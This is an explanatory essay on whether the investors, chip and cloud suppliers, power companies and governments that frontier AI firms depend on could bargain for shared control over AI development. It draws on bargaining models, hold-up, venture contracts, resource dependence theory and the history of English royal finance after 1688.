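# Frontier AI firms' dependence on investors, suppliers and governments as bargaining leverage

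## How depending on others gives them leverage

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. If AI develops as these firms expect, one of them may gain great power over markets and perhaps over governments. For now, they depend on others for money, chips that only a few companies make, data centres, electricity and government permission. Can those who provide these things demand a say in how the AI is built and used? Could they still do so once a firm earns enough to fund itself?

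This would take the kind of bargain that political scientists call a pact. In a definition from 1980s research on how dictatorships end, a pact is an explicit, though not always public, agreement among a small number of actors to rewrite the rules for exercising power and guarantee each other's vital interests. Each side agrees to hold back some of its capacity to hurt the other. Pacts come about when neither side can do without the other or impose the arrangement it likes best. A ruler with enough resources and a united following can dictate terms instead.

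Rulers who ran short of money had to ask for it from people who could refuse, and some of those people asked for a share in government in return. Frontier AI firms also have to ask people who can refuse, because they need to raise large sums and rent large numbers of computers.

A pact shares power among a few parties that are usually well placed already. They tend to keep the wider public out of the decisions they divide among themselves, so this kind of shared power is not democracy. A pact between an AI firm and its largest cloud provider, for example, would give a say to the cloud provider but to no one else outside the firm.

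### What each outsider can refuse

An outsider, in what follows, is anyone whose cooperation the firm needs and cannot command.

- Investors can decline to fund the next round or to roll over a debt.
- Chipmakers can decline to sell processors, or ship them to a competitor first.
- Cloud providers, which rent out data-centre capacity, can let a lease lapse or give scarce machines to another tenant.
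- Power companies and grid operators can refuse a connection, or take years over it.
- Governments can withhold building permits, export licences and public contracts, and in the last resort they can forbid the business.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon alone between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

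One outside company can hold several of these roles. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its models to their own customers and compete with it. A dispute with either could therefore threaten Anthropic's funding, computing power and sales at once. But Amazon would also lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Those losses limit Amazon's leverage, because leverage is the ability to win terms by credibly threatening to withhold something, and a threat is credible only to the extent that the company making it can bear the consequences.

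### Bargaining with an outside option

Economists model this using outside options. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no agreement. The surplus is the value of the joint project minus both sides' outside options, or the value that exists only if they agree. Under the equal-split rule, each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus. If the project is worth *V* and the outside options are *a* for the firm and *b* for the supplier, the firm gets *a* + (*V* − *a* − *b*)/2.

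Suppose a firm and its supplier can make 100 together on a project. Without the supplier, the firm could make 40 some other way, and without the firm, the supplier could make 10. Working together therefore creates a surplus of 50. If they split it equally, the firm gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the supplier gets 10 + 25 = 35. Now suppose the firm could make 80 with a second, slightly worse supplier. The surplus from dealing with the first supplier shrinks to 10, and the split becomes 85 and 15. The first supplier's product is as useful as before, but the supplier gets less than half of what it did because the firm now has a better alternative.

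A better outside option helps the supplier in the same way. If the single supplier in the earlier example had a queue of other buyers, giving it an outside option of 50, the surplus would again be 10, but the firm would now get 45 and the supplier 55. If the supplier could make more than 60 elsewhere, there would be no deal, because the two could do better apart.

Under the rule, each side always loses half the surplus if bargaining breaks down. In the first case, each would lose 25 by walking away. Once there is a second supplier, each would lose only 5. An alternative supplier therefore makes refusal less harmful to both sides, and an outsider whose refusal would barely hurt the firm has very little leverage.

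An equal split is used mostly because it is the natural assumption when neither side is more patient or more skilled than the other. In *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture slides from the Wharton School, Goldstein uses this rule (technically called Nash bargaining) to divide the value of a failed firm's assets between a creditor and a buyer. But where many investors compete to fund one entrepreneur, he gives the entrepreneur all the bargaining power, and the investors only get their money back. Which assumption suits a frontier AI firm depends on how many others could supply what it needs, and the answer may differ between money and chips.

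An AI firm needs several inputs at once, and chips are no use without electricity. Goldstein works through a 1996 model by Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein in which two creditors each hold a claim on a different asset, and the assets are worth more together than apart. A manager who has the cash but tries to avoid paying keeps less when he faces two such creditors than when he faces one, because he has to satisfy both. But if the firm really is broke, an outside buyer also has to satisfy both, so buyers are less likely to come forward and the creditors recover less. The first result matters more for AI firms. A separate supplier of another indispensable input leaves the firm with a smaller share of the whole, whereas a second supplier of the same input weakens the outsiders' bargaining position.

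The supplier could take its 35 as a higher price, shares, or a say in how the firm uses its models. Suppose the supplier values a veto over model releases at 3, and the firm's leaders would pay up to 12 to avoid granting one. The two sides will settle on money, because the firm would pay more to avoid the veto than it is worth to the supplier. A government that values the same veto at 20, more than the firm would pay to avoid it, would insist on it. Leverage limits how much an outsider can ask for, but most suppliers want money, while other outsiders may want something else.

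### Hold-up

Outside options can also change after the two sides have signed a contract. The classic account is *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), which examines why companies buy some of their suppliers and only sign contracts with others. It uses a printing press as an example.

The owner of the press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. He just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and he has to recover $4,000 a day on the purchase. Moving the installed press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs. A second publisher could use it where it stands, but would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and offer barely more than $3,500. The owner does best to accept, which transfers nearly $2,000 a day from him to the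 publisher. Without the second publisher, he could lose up to $3,000 a day, since he would accept any rent above $2,500, the sum of the running cost and the $1,000 he could get by moving the press.

This is called hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot move. The owner could have put his money into something else before he bought the press, but afterwards his best alternative was whatever the second publisher would pay.

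The publisher is also exposed. A newspaper that cannot print tonight loses tomorrow's edition, so the press owner can pretend the press has broken down, or threaten to remove it, and ask for more than $5,500. A sound contract does not entirely prevent this, because the publisher could lose editions while a court hears the case. The risk depends on how urgently the publisher needs the press. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not, because books can be printed later and on a press anywhere in the country.

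An AI firm racing its competitors looks more like the newspaper. If its chips arrive six months late, the damage may far exceed their price. But a cloud provider that builds a data centre for one enormous tenant is in the press owner's position, because it may struggle to find another tenant. One protection is a contract that requires the tenant to pay whether or not it uses the machines. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported from an earlier, confidential prospectus that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of usage, about 80% of the spending it planned over a decade. Such a clause weakens the firm's threat to leave, but it does less to stop a supplier from delivering late.

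Klein and colleagues expected people who fear hold-up to keep standby facilities they would not otherwise want, or to invest less in anything that ties them to one partner. The most thorough remedy is to own the asset. A cheaper one is the prospect of future business, which a supplier loses if it cheats. Reuters noted that Anthropic, already a customer of Amazon and Google, also signed a cloud deal with Microsoft. Whatever the motive, each additional provider gives Anthropic a better alternative when it bargains with the others.

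### Control rights and cash-flow rights

An investor with leverage can use it to obtain cash-flow rights, which are claims on a share of the profits or sale value, or control rights, which are rights to make or block decisions through votes, board seats and vetoes. An ordinary share carries some of each, but contracts can separate them completely, so an investor can own 20% of a firm and have no say in its decisions.

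Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, read the contracts behind 213 venture capital investments in 119 young companies. Investors and founders routinely negotiated profit shares, board seats, votes and liquidation rights separately, and often tied them to performance. If the company did badly, the investors obtained full control. If it did very well, they kept their claim on the profits but gave up most of their control. These contracts are not a reliable guide to what a firm seeking billions would sign, because they came from 14 investment firms with which the researchers had a relationship, most date from the late 1990s, and the median investment was $4.5 million.

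An investor's percentage of a firm is a poor guide to its influence there, because a larger financial stake can even mean less control. *Venture Capital Meets Contract Theory*, a theoretical article, considers an investor that will put effort into advising a company only if it has a large stake in the company's success. That stake would also tempt the investor to interfere, so the entrepreneur does better to keep control.

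### When a firm short of cash gives up control

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of when investors get control, and *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* (Bolton, 2014) retraces the reasoning. No contract can list every future decision, so someone has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Who decides matters only if the investor and the founder want different things. The investor wants money. The founder wants money too, but also gets non-financial rewards from the venture, such as prestige or the satisfaction of building it, which economists call private benefits.

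Goldstein's simplified version of the model has two states of the business and two choices. The numbers below are invented to fit it. The founder has no money of her own, the investor must put in 65, good and bad times are equally likely, and the investor gets all the money the project makes.

| Business | Choice | Money | Founder's private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Hold back | 60 | 5 | 65 |
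| Bad | Expand | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Good | Hold back | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Good | Expand | 70 | 40 | 110 |

Expansion is the better choice only in good times. The founder always wants it and the investor never does.

Put the founder in charge. In good times she expands and the investor gets 70. In bad times she threatens to expand, and the investor has to pay her 40 to hold back, which leaves him with 20. The right decision gets made either way, but he can expect only 45 on average for his 65, so he never invests. Now put the investor in charge. He can expect 70 and will gladly invest, but in good times he holds back and 25 of value goes to waste. The founder would happily pay him the 10 he would lose by expanding. She has no cash, and she cannot hand over her satisfaction. (Even if competition forced him to give her his spare 5 at the start, it would not be enough.)

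The arrangement that works gives the investor control in bad times and the founder control in good times. The investor can then expect exactly 65, and the better choice gets made in both states. Ordinary debt works similarly, since the lender takes control if the borrower defaults and otherwise leaves the borrower alone. A firm short of cash may therefore have to let investors take control when it performs badly, because it could not get the money on any other terms. But if the founder's private wishes happened to lead her to the better choice in both states, she could keep control throughout. In a related model, Dessein finds in *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances* that investors hold less formal control the more resources the entrepreneur has.

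The contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg collected fit this theory well, but a comment published under the original paper's title, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that the main result needs an additional condition. Bolton concedes that "private benefits" is a vague notion and that he and Aghion imposed the limits on contracts somewhat arbitrarily. He also recalls that their first version left out private benefits and just made the founder more optimistic than the investor about risky projects, but colleagues talked them out of it. That version may suit AI firms better, since founders and backers can sincerely disagree about how much a still larger model will be worth.

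Another limit, which matters more for AI than for most businesses, is that the investor in this model cares only about money and takes control to be repaid. If holding back a dangerous product would cost revenue, an investor who had just taken over a struggling AI firm might well release it sooner than the founders would have.

### A scale of shared control

"A say in the firm" can range from a quarterly letter to the power to shut it down. A six-step scale, from weak to strong, makes different deals comparable.

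| Step | What the outsider can do | What the firm's leaders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Receive reports, such as safety test results | Anything they like |
| Consultation | Give a view before a decision | Ignore it |
| Outside audit | Inspect systems and records, or send someone who does | Carry on after a bad finding, and bear the embarrassment |
| Board seats | Vote on strategy and on who runs the firm | Outvote a minority |
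| Veto | Block a particular decision, such as a model release | Continue whatever is already under way |
| Power to halt | Order the firm to stop training a model or switch one off | Appeal, or wait |

Shared control in the strict sense means that someone outside the leadership can block or decide how the firm builds or uses its AI. A veto or a power to halt qualifies, but the first three steps do not, though they may help an outsider who is preparing to ask for more. Whether board seats qualify depends on how many outsiders hold. A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, while a single seat may amount to little more than consultation with better access to documents.

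What a right covers matters as much as its place on the scale. Investors commonly negotiate vetoes over mergers or new share issues, but these vetoes leave the firm free to train and release whatever it wants. A supplier's freedom to stop shipping chips may halt a project, but it is not on the scale because it gives the supplier no right to decide anything inside the firm. The supplier would have to obtain such a right in exchange for agreeing to keep shipping.

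## Three views of what the dependence is worth

A chipmaker could refuse to keep supplying an AI firm unless the firm gave it a veto. People disagree about whether anyone would strike such a bargain. Some work on power and supply chains suggests that investors, suppliers and governments can turn the firms' dependence into shared control. Other evidence suggests that investors will settle for returns, suppliers for sales and governments for obedience. Some recent writing on AI implies that all three have leverage now but will lose it as AI improves.

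Most of the sources for these views are about something broader than AI firms, such as organisations, sanctions or the place of ordinary people in the economy. Each view, as applied to AI firms, therefore combines the work of several people, some of whom might not accept it.

### Dependence can be turned into shared control

This view rests on an old idea in sociology, that power "resides implicitly in the other's dependency" (Emerson 1962, *Power-Dependence Relations*). Emerson objected to describing a person or group simply as powerful, because the description means nothing until we know over whom they have power. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another.

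A's dependence on B increases with how much A wants something that B can provide. It decreases with how easily A can get that thing elsewhere, taking into account what A would give up by doing so. Emerson defined B's power over A as the amount of A's resistance that B could overcome, and set it equal to A's dependence on B: *P*(B over A) = *D*(A on B). In one of his examples, a home builder needs a loan. The more he wants to build, the more power the lender has over him, and each additional lender reduces that power.

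Outside options work in much the same way, but Emerson's definition covers more than the division of money, because the resistance that power overcomes can concern anything. He suggested that someone who depends on a friend for love and respect might follow that friend into crime. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies only chips could ask for a veto over model releases. A supplier that has never made such a demand may still have power, because power in this sense is a potential that shows only when one side asks for something the other would rather refuse.

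Emerson thought the use of power was limited by what the rest of the group would support. A dean can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean used the same threats to get his car polished. A government that asks to test a model before release could probably count on similar backing. A chipmaker that wanted to choose which models its customers released might not, since its other customers would have good reason to object.

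In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built what scholars call resource dependence theory on Emerson's idea. They wrote that every organisation depends on others for its survival, and that this makes outside control of it "both possible and almost inevitable".

*Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, a set of university course notes by Jaquette, lists three things that decide how much one organisation depends on another: how badly it needs the resource, how much freedom the supplier has to decide who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Every organisation needs electricity, for example, but an electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it. This applies more to an office than to a new data centre, which needs a very large connection and may wait years for one.

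Outsiders who control a critical resource can affect an organisation's decisions by influencing who gets its top jobs, according to Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the research. An organisation may also invite a supplier, customer or lender onto its board, which Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, call "trading sovereignty for support". This is close to a pact, because the organisation gives up some of its freedom and the outsider gains a reason to help it survive.

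Giving way once also encourages further demands, because outsiders take past success as a sign that they will succeed again. An outsider who began by asking for safety reports might work up to a veto. But Nienhüser explains that organisations can dodge a demand by appearing to have met it already, withholding information, or defining the test of compliance themselves. An AI firm that wrote its own safety tests and then announced that it had passed them could be dodging in this way. Pfeffer and Salancik described these responses but did not work out when an organisation will comply and when it will dodge, which an outsider hoping for shared control would most need to know.

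Reviewers also differ on how good the evidence is. Nienhüser concludes that research has confirmed the theory well. Davis and Cobb are more reserved, because the original studies of mergers and board seats compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the companies in them. They cite older research on US states, which found higher literacy in states with more immigrants, even though immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. Mergers and board seats are also quite different from a veto over a product. Pfeffer and Salancik examined government control through a case study of American defence contractors, whose position is closer to that of an AI firm.

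A government can use a firm's dependence on a supplier to make demands of the firm, because it can order the supplier to withhold the input. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, examine how states use international economic networks in this way. As a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, since that is usually cheaper and more useful, so a few hubs end up handling much of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for business reasons, and governments with authority over the hubs later discover that they can use them for coercion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, calls the result a "bargaining advantage" over others in the network.

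A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires legal or physical authority over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that allow the government to act. The United States and its allies had both for the messaging network that banks use to arrange international transfers, so they could watch the traffic and shut others out as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states lose access.

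For AI, the hub would be a leading chipmaker or cloud provider. Watching corresponds to the lowest step of shared control, which is receiving information. A government could also obtain a veto by threatening to cut a firm off. Farrell and Newman's evidence supports only part of this. Their cases concern bank messages and internet traffic, and they focus mainly on coercion across borders. A government that pressured a company at home would also face that company's lawyers, employees and customers. Farrell and Newman observe that people often resist giving their government such powers for fear that it will use them at home.

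Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute (the chips and data-centre capacity AI runs on) is unusually easy to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share, and one person's use of them doesn't leave less for others. Compute differs from them in four ways.

- It is detectable. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
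- It is excludable. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a particular customer.
- It is quantifiable. People can measure, report and verify how much of it a firm has.
- Its supply is concentrated. A few companies dominate several steps of production, including chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

Sastry and colleagues expect these properties to help policymakers see who is building what, steer compute towards useful projects and enforce rules. They count company leaders and standards bodies as policymakers, along with governments. Their suggestions include an international register of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers on the compute used for training, and "multiparty control" to prevent risky training runs. Multiparty control is the closest of these to shared control, because more than one party would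 have a say in whether a run goes ahead.

Outsiders can count chips and withhold them, but this does not settle who should have the right to do so. The authors disagree among themselves about which of their suggestions would be desirable, and they list concentration of power among the risks. A government that could halt every large training run on its own would have taken control from the firms without sharing it.

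### The outsiders will ask for something else

Outsiders who could demand a share of control may not want one. The case for this view has to be put together from several sources written for other purposes.

Suppliers and investors mostly want money, so a firm that strongly objects to giving them a veto can usually pay them to drop the demand. Resource dependence theorists would reply that managers also want power, and Davis and Cobb think that power often explains an organisation's strategy better than profit does. But the managers in their account mainly want their organisation to survive, keep its autonomy and have stable dealings with others. A cloud provider can get that stability from a long contract, without any say over which models its customer releases.

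The history of board seats also supports this view. Davis and Cobb report that by the 1990s, large companies rarely shared directors with their major suppliers, customers or bankers. Directors have a legal duty of loyalty to the company on whose board they sit, and executives generally thought it unwise to give a supplier a seat. Their caution is understandable, since the supplier's representative would be in an awkward position whenever the board discussed what to pay for supplies.

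American law adds another obstacle, because the Clayton Act of 1914 stops competing companies from sharing directors. Amazon and Google both compete with Anthropic, so either might violate the Act by putting one of its own directors on Anthropic's board. However, this evidence comes mostly from large, established corporations. Kaplan and Stromberg found that venture capital investors in young companies routinely negotiated for board seats, and a frontier AI firm resembles both kinds of company in some ways.

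Governments may want obedience. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States used its position in financial networks to gather information and cut adversaries off. It wanted other countries and foreign companies to follow its policy on matters such as Iran's nuclear programme, and it could achieve this without a permanent role in their decisions. A government might likewise order an AI firm to stop serving a hostile country, or to accept a military contract, without caring how the firm trains its next model.

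Obedience and shared control overlap here. A government that can forbid sales to a particular country already has some say in how the firm's AI is used, but the order covers only one narrow matter and leaves everything else to the firm's leaders.

Even outsiders who wanted more would have to compete with one another. Emerson illustrates this with children at play. Two children who have only each other to play with take turns. If one of them makes another friend, he needs the first child less and gradually comes to dominate him. The first child and the newcomer could restore the balance by becoming friends, since each would then have somebody else to play with. They could also deal with the popular child jointly, which Emerson treats separately, as a coalition.

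Cloud providers that bargain separately have little leverage, because an AI firm can turn to their competitors. If Google demanded a veto over Anthropic's models and stopped supplying computing power when Anthropic refused, Amazon and Microsoft could take the business. Google would have to persuade them to make the same demand, and each provider would gain by dropping it and supplying Anthropic. This reasoning applies to companies that sell the same thing. It does not apply to the only maker of an essential machine, or to a chipmaker and a power company, since neither can replace the other.

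Switching providers is also harder than it looks. BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a law firm's analysis of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, calls Anthropic's position "managed dependence". Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and does not appear to have promised to rely on any one of them. But once engineers have tuned a family of models to one kind of chip, moving those models to another takes a lot of work and may make them run less well. Having three suppliers therefore gives Anthropic only limited freedom to switch, at least in the middle of a project.

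The last reason to doubt that outsiders will press for control is that many of them would lose by harming the firm. BCLP finds "significant interdependence" in both sets of deals. Amazon, for instance, could lose both the value of its stake in Anthropic and Anthropic's business as a customer. When a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products, critics call the arrangement circular financing. Emerson thought a weaker party could strengthen its position by giving the stronger one more to gain from the relationship, and a firm does this when it sells shares to a supplier.

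Yet Emerson held that two parties who depend on each other equally still have power over each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's dependence on its cloud provider is 5 and the provider's dependence on the firm is 2. The provider then has what Emerson calls a power advantage of 3. If the provider's dependence also rises to 5, the advantage disappears, but each side can still overcome a good deal of resistance from the other. If each side's dependence were only 1, they would also be balanced but would have hardly any influence over each other.

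So a provider with a large stake in an AI firm may still get its way on things it cares about. But if both companies expect to profit from building larger models quickly, neither has much reason to ask the other to slow down, however much influence it has.

### The leverage is real but expires

If an outsider does want shared control and has the means to demand it, the opportunity may not last. The best-developed arguments for this view are about workers and citizens. *The Intelligence Curse*, which Drago and Laine published in 2025, starts from the race to build AI that could do all the work people do. Companies now need employees and states need taxpayers, so both have selfish reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Once AI does the work, states and companies "no longer have an incentive to care about regular people". The paper compares them to rentier states, which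 live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and co-authors, describes a related danger, that people will lose influence over the economy, government and other systems they rely on as AI takes over more of what they do. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. The paper argues that it could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take more research, international coordination, regulation and other large changes in society.

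These arguments are about dependence on people in general. Applying them to firms' suppliers requires a further step, which works better for investors than for chipmakers.

A firm whose products earn enough can do without investors' money. This is consistent with resource dependence theory, in which, Nienhüser notes, an organisation with large reserves of its own depends less on others. Dessein likewise finds that investors hold less formal control over entrepreneurs with more resources. But a company that replaces its employees with AI needs more chips and electricity to run it. In Emerson's terms, it becomes less dependent on workers and more dependent on chipmakers. The process that Drago and Laine fear could therefore give chipmakers more leverage than they have today, unless the firm also finds other ways to get chips.

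An AI firm that depends on others has every reason to look for alternatives. Emerson thought that lopsided relationships were unstable, because a stronger party that uses its power drives the weaker one to reduce its dependence. An AI firm could find methods that need fewer chips, sign up more suppliers or design chips itself. It could also join other AI firms in refusing a chipmaker's terms, so that the chipmaker had nowhere else to sell. An investor, supplier or government that demanded a veto would thus give the firm a reason to reduce its dependence sooner, while one that never demanded anything might keep its leverage for longer but gain nothing from it.

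Countries have tried to escape dependence in the same way. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the undersea cables that carried messages about international trade, and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication, as Farrell and Newman recount. Sastry and colleagues expect attempts to govern AI through compute to run into similar trouble. Better algorithms and hardware could make the controls less effective, and the controls give people an incentive to evade them or develop separate supplies.

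It is unclear how quickly any of this would free a firm. Farrell and Newman stress that established hubs are hard to displace, because a challenger needs a better product and also has to persuade many others to switch at about the same time. Their point applies most directly to networks such as payment systems, which become more useful as more people join. It also applies to chips to the extent that engineers have built their software around one company's designs, but a single rich firm may be able to change its own software without waiting for others.

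*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be reasonable when those people are workers scattered across the economy, but it is much weaker when they include a government that can stop chip shipments, because such a government could interrupt the progress that was supposed to make it irrelevant. It would still have to act in time, and it might not if it doubted the danger or feared falling behind another country.

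A party that expects to lose leverage would do best to bargain early and ask for something that does not depend on its being needed later. Otherwise it may end up with an obsolescing bargain, in which its terms worsen once the other side no longer needs what it supplied.

### Where the views part

Parts of all three views could be true. For example, investors might want only returns and lose their leverage first, while governments might want shared control and keep the means to demand it for decades. How much weight each view deserves depends on several facts.

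The hope that AI firms' dependence will lead them to share control is appealing largely because some rulers who ran short of money gave others a say in government. The case for it would be weaker if most rulers who ran short found another lender or seized what they needed. The comparison also depends on the conditions. A king who faced an assembly that could refuse him taxes is a poor guide to how a firm will act when it can choose among several eager investors.

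Contracts and government demands are better evidence of what outsiders want than theories about their motives. A veto over model releases would be strong evidence against the belief that outsiders care only for money and obedience. A board seat would be weaker evidence, particularly if the investor used it to protect its shares. The absence of such terms is harder to interpret, because an outsider may have wanted them and failed to get them, or may never have asked.

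Outsiders' ability to withhold what they supply may well differ for money, chips and electricity. If it does, it makes little sense to treat the firms' dependence as one thing. A chipmaker with other buyers waiting can refuse a customer, but a cloud provider with an empty data centre may not be able to. Governments can compel suppliers to withhold if their laws allow it, but this works only if the firm cannot get what it needs from abroad.

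A firm that covers its costs no longer needs investors' money to stay open, but it may still want that money to grow faster than its competitors. Even a very profitable firm needs someone willing to sell it chips. The view that leverage expires as revenue grows is strongest if firms can use their income to build or buy replacements for their suppliers, and weakest if all additional revenue comes from customers whose requests require still more compute.

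The dependence is worth more if the concessions it produces last after the firm's need has passed. A veto is of little use if the firm can repeal it once it has the money and chips it wants. But if outsiders can obtain a right that the firm cannot take back, they need leverage only until both sides have signed.

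## Whether financial strain made past rulers share power

A ruler who runs short of money can borrow, sell property, spend less, seize what he needs or ask his subjects to pay more. Several of these options let him govern as before. Whether anyone else gains a say in government depends largely on which options he still has and whose wealth he can draw on.

### Why rulers defer to people who can leave

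Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government seeking revenue may benefit from bargaining with the people it taxes, because they pay more willingly if it defers to their views on policy. The bargain tends to favour taxpayers more when their assets are mobile.

An invented example shows why. A king wants to tax landowners and merchants at 30%, and each group owns 100. The landowners hold fields, while the merchants hold coin, ships and goods. The merchants object to the king's plan to attack a country they trade with. They will hide 80 of their 100 or send it abroad if he attacks, but will keep all 100 within his reach if he calls off the war.

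| Group | Tax if the king goes to war | Tax if he calls it off | Gain from conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Merchants | 6 | 30 | 24 |

If the war is worth 10 to the king, he will give it up to please the merchants. He would not do so for the landowners, who may hate the war just as much but cannot move their fields. He also would not do so if the merchants could move only 20 of their 100, because he would collect 24 during the war and only 6 more by calling it off.

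The king has changed a policy here, but he has not given anyone a vote. He might go further if he expected to need the merchants every year and they did not trust him to keep his word. Bates and Lien built their model with the rise of Western Europe's parliaments in mind, and they think it helps explain both the origins and the limits of democracy. People who can withdraw their wealth gain influence, while everyone else may pay without gaining any.

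Investors can take uncommitted money elsewhere, much as merchants could move their coin out of a ruler's reach. A company that has already built a data centre for one AI firm is more like a landowner with fields, because it can't easily move what it has built.

Mobility may not be the whole explanation, even for England. A research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network argues that the English state drew powerful landowners into Parliament because it was strong enough to tax them, which gave them a reason to watch how it spent the money. The rich could ignore a state too weak to tax them. In this account, people demand a say when they cannot escape taxation, which is nearly the opposite of what Bates and Lien propose. Both explanations could still hold if people who cannot leave want a say and can get one by refusing to pay.

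### England after 1688

The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, tried most of the alternatives to sharing power. Crown lands supplied about half of royal income at the start, and James I and Charles I sold what was left of them to cover their expenses, which reduced their later income. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) reports that James took in £450,000 and spent £486,000 in 1617.

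James also used threats to borrow money. In 1617 he borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest, but the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. When Charles demanded a loan in 1626, his officials imprisoned leading refusers or prepared to ship them abroad for military service. In 1640 his government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety.

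Parliament offered kings new taxes in exchange for limits on their power, but the kings often refused and sent Parliament home. North and Weingast point out that withholding taxes made Parliament's problem worse, because the king then looked harder for other people's wealth to take. In the 1630s, higher customs duties almost allowed Charles to manage without Parliament. His opponents won only by fighting a civil war, and North and Weingast think they would probably have failed if he had had a standing army.

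After the monarchy returned in 1660, the quarrel resumed. Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt in 1672. His brother James II tried to depend less on Parliament. Pincus and Robinson argue in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?* that James wanted to reorganise England's colonies and its trade with India into an empire that would pay its own way and fill his treasury with little parliamentary oversight. In 1688 his opponents, who by then included many of his former supporters, removed him in the Glorious Revolution. Parliament gave the throne to the Dutch leader William of Orange and his wife Mary.

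Parliament had granted James most of his revenue for life. It granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six months, and then one, four and five years. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, measures the threat of letting revenue expire as the discounted value of that revenue divided by total income, or *T*(1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ/(*P* + *T*). Here *T* is the yearly revenue that will end after *n* years unless Parliament renews it, *P* is the permanent revenue, and *r* is the rate at which the Crown discounts the future.

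William and Mary received about £2.9 million a year, and Cox counts £0.69 million of it as permanent. Parliament could end the remaining £2.2 million or so, and he assumes it could do so within a year. Discounted at 10%, that is £2 million, or 69% of their income, compared with 7% for James.

The deadlines also helped Parliament win a veto over new government debt. William resisted until 1693, when he desperately needed money for a war with France and one of his customs grants was about to run out. In the years before the revolution, Parliament had authorised loans worth about 5% of royal income a year. Between 1688 and 1690 the figure rose to 75%, and it was still 46% in 1699–1700, after the war had ended.

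Parliament now set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to one loan became the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, and the rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the government more because the king could no longer change the terms of a loan by himself.

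Interest rates are the most disputed part of this argument. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, and that Britain paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. Cox replies that lenders deal with an untrustworthy ruler mainly by limiting how much they lend, because a higher rate makes default more tempting. Pincus and Robinson agree that lenders had rationed credit to the Stuarts. If so, the amount borrowed is a better test than the rate, and England's long-term debt grew from nothing before 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715.

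Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about which power mattered. They stress that Parliament could stop the king from breaking his agreements with lenders. Cox thinks nobody could veto a default when the taxes set aside for a loan fell short, since either the king or Parliament could cause one by refusing to approve more. Parliament could, however, block a new loan. Similarly, an outsider bargaining with an AI firm might find it easier to block the training of a new model than to make a firm with no money keep an old promise.

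It is still puzzling that William gave in. Pincus and Robinson point out that his poverty was partly his own doing. He let Parliament abolish a hearth tax that had brought James £200,000 a year, and he chose to fight an enormously expensive war. Louis XIV of France fought the same war without giving up much of his authority.

They argue that William cared most about stopping Louis, and that only the Whigs, the party closest to the new commercial wealth, would pay for the large land war this required. The rival Tories wanted a cheaper war, fought mostly at sea. In return for funding William's war, the Whigs got a state that served their interests. William was short of money largely because he wanted to fight such an expensive war. An AI firm racing to build larger models would be short of money for a similar reason.

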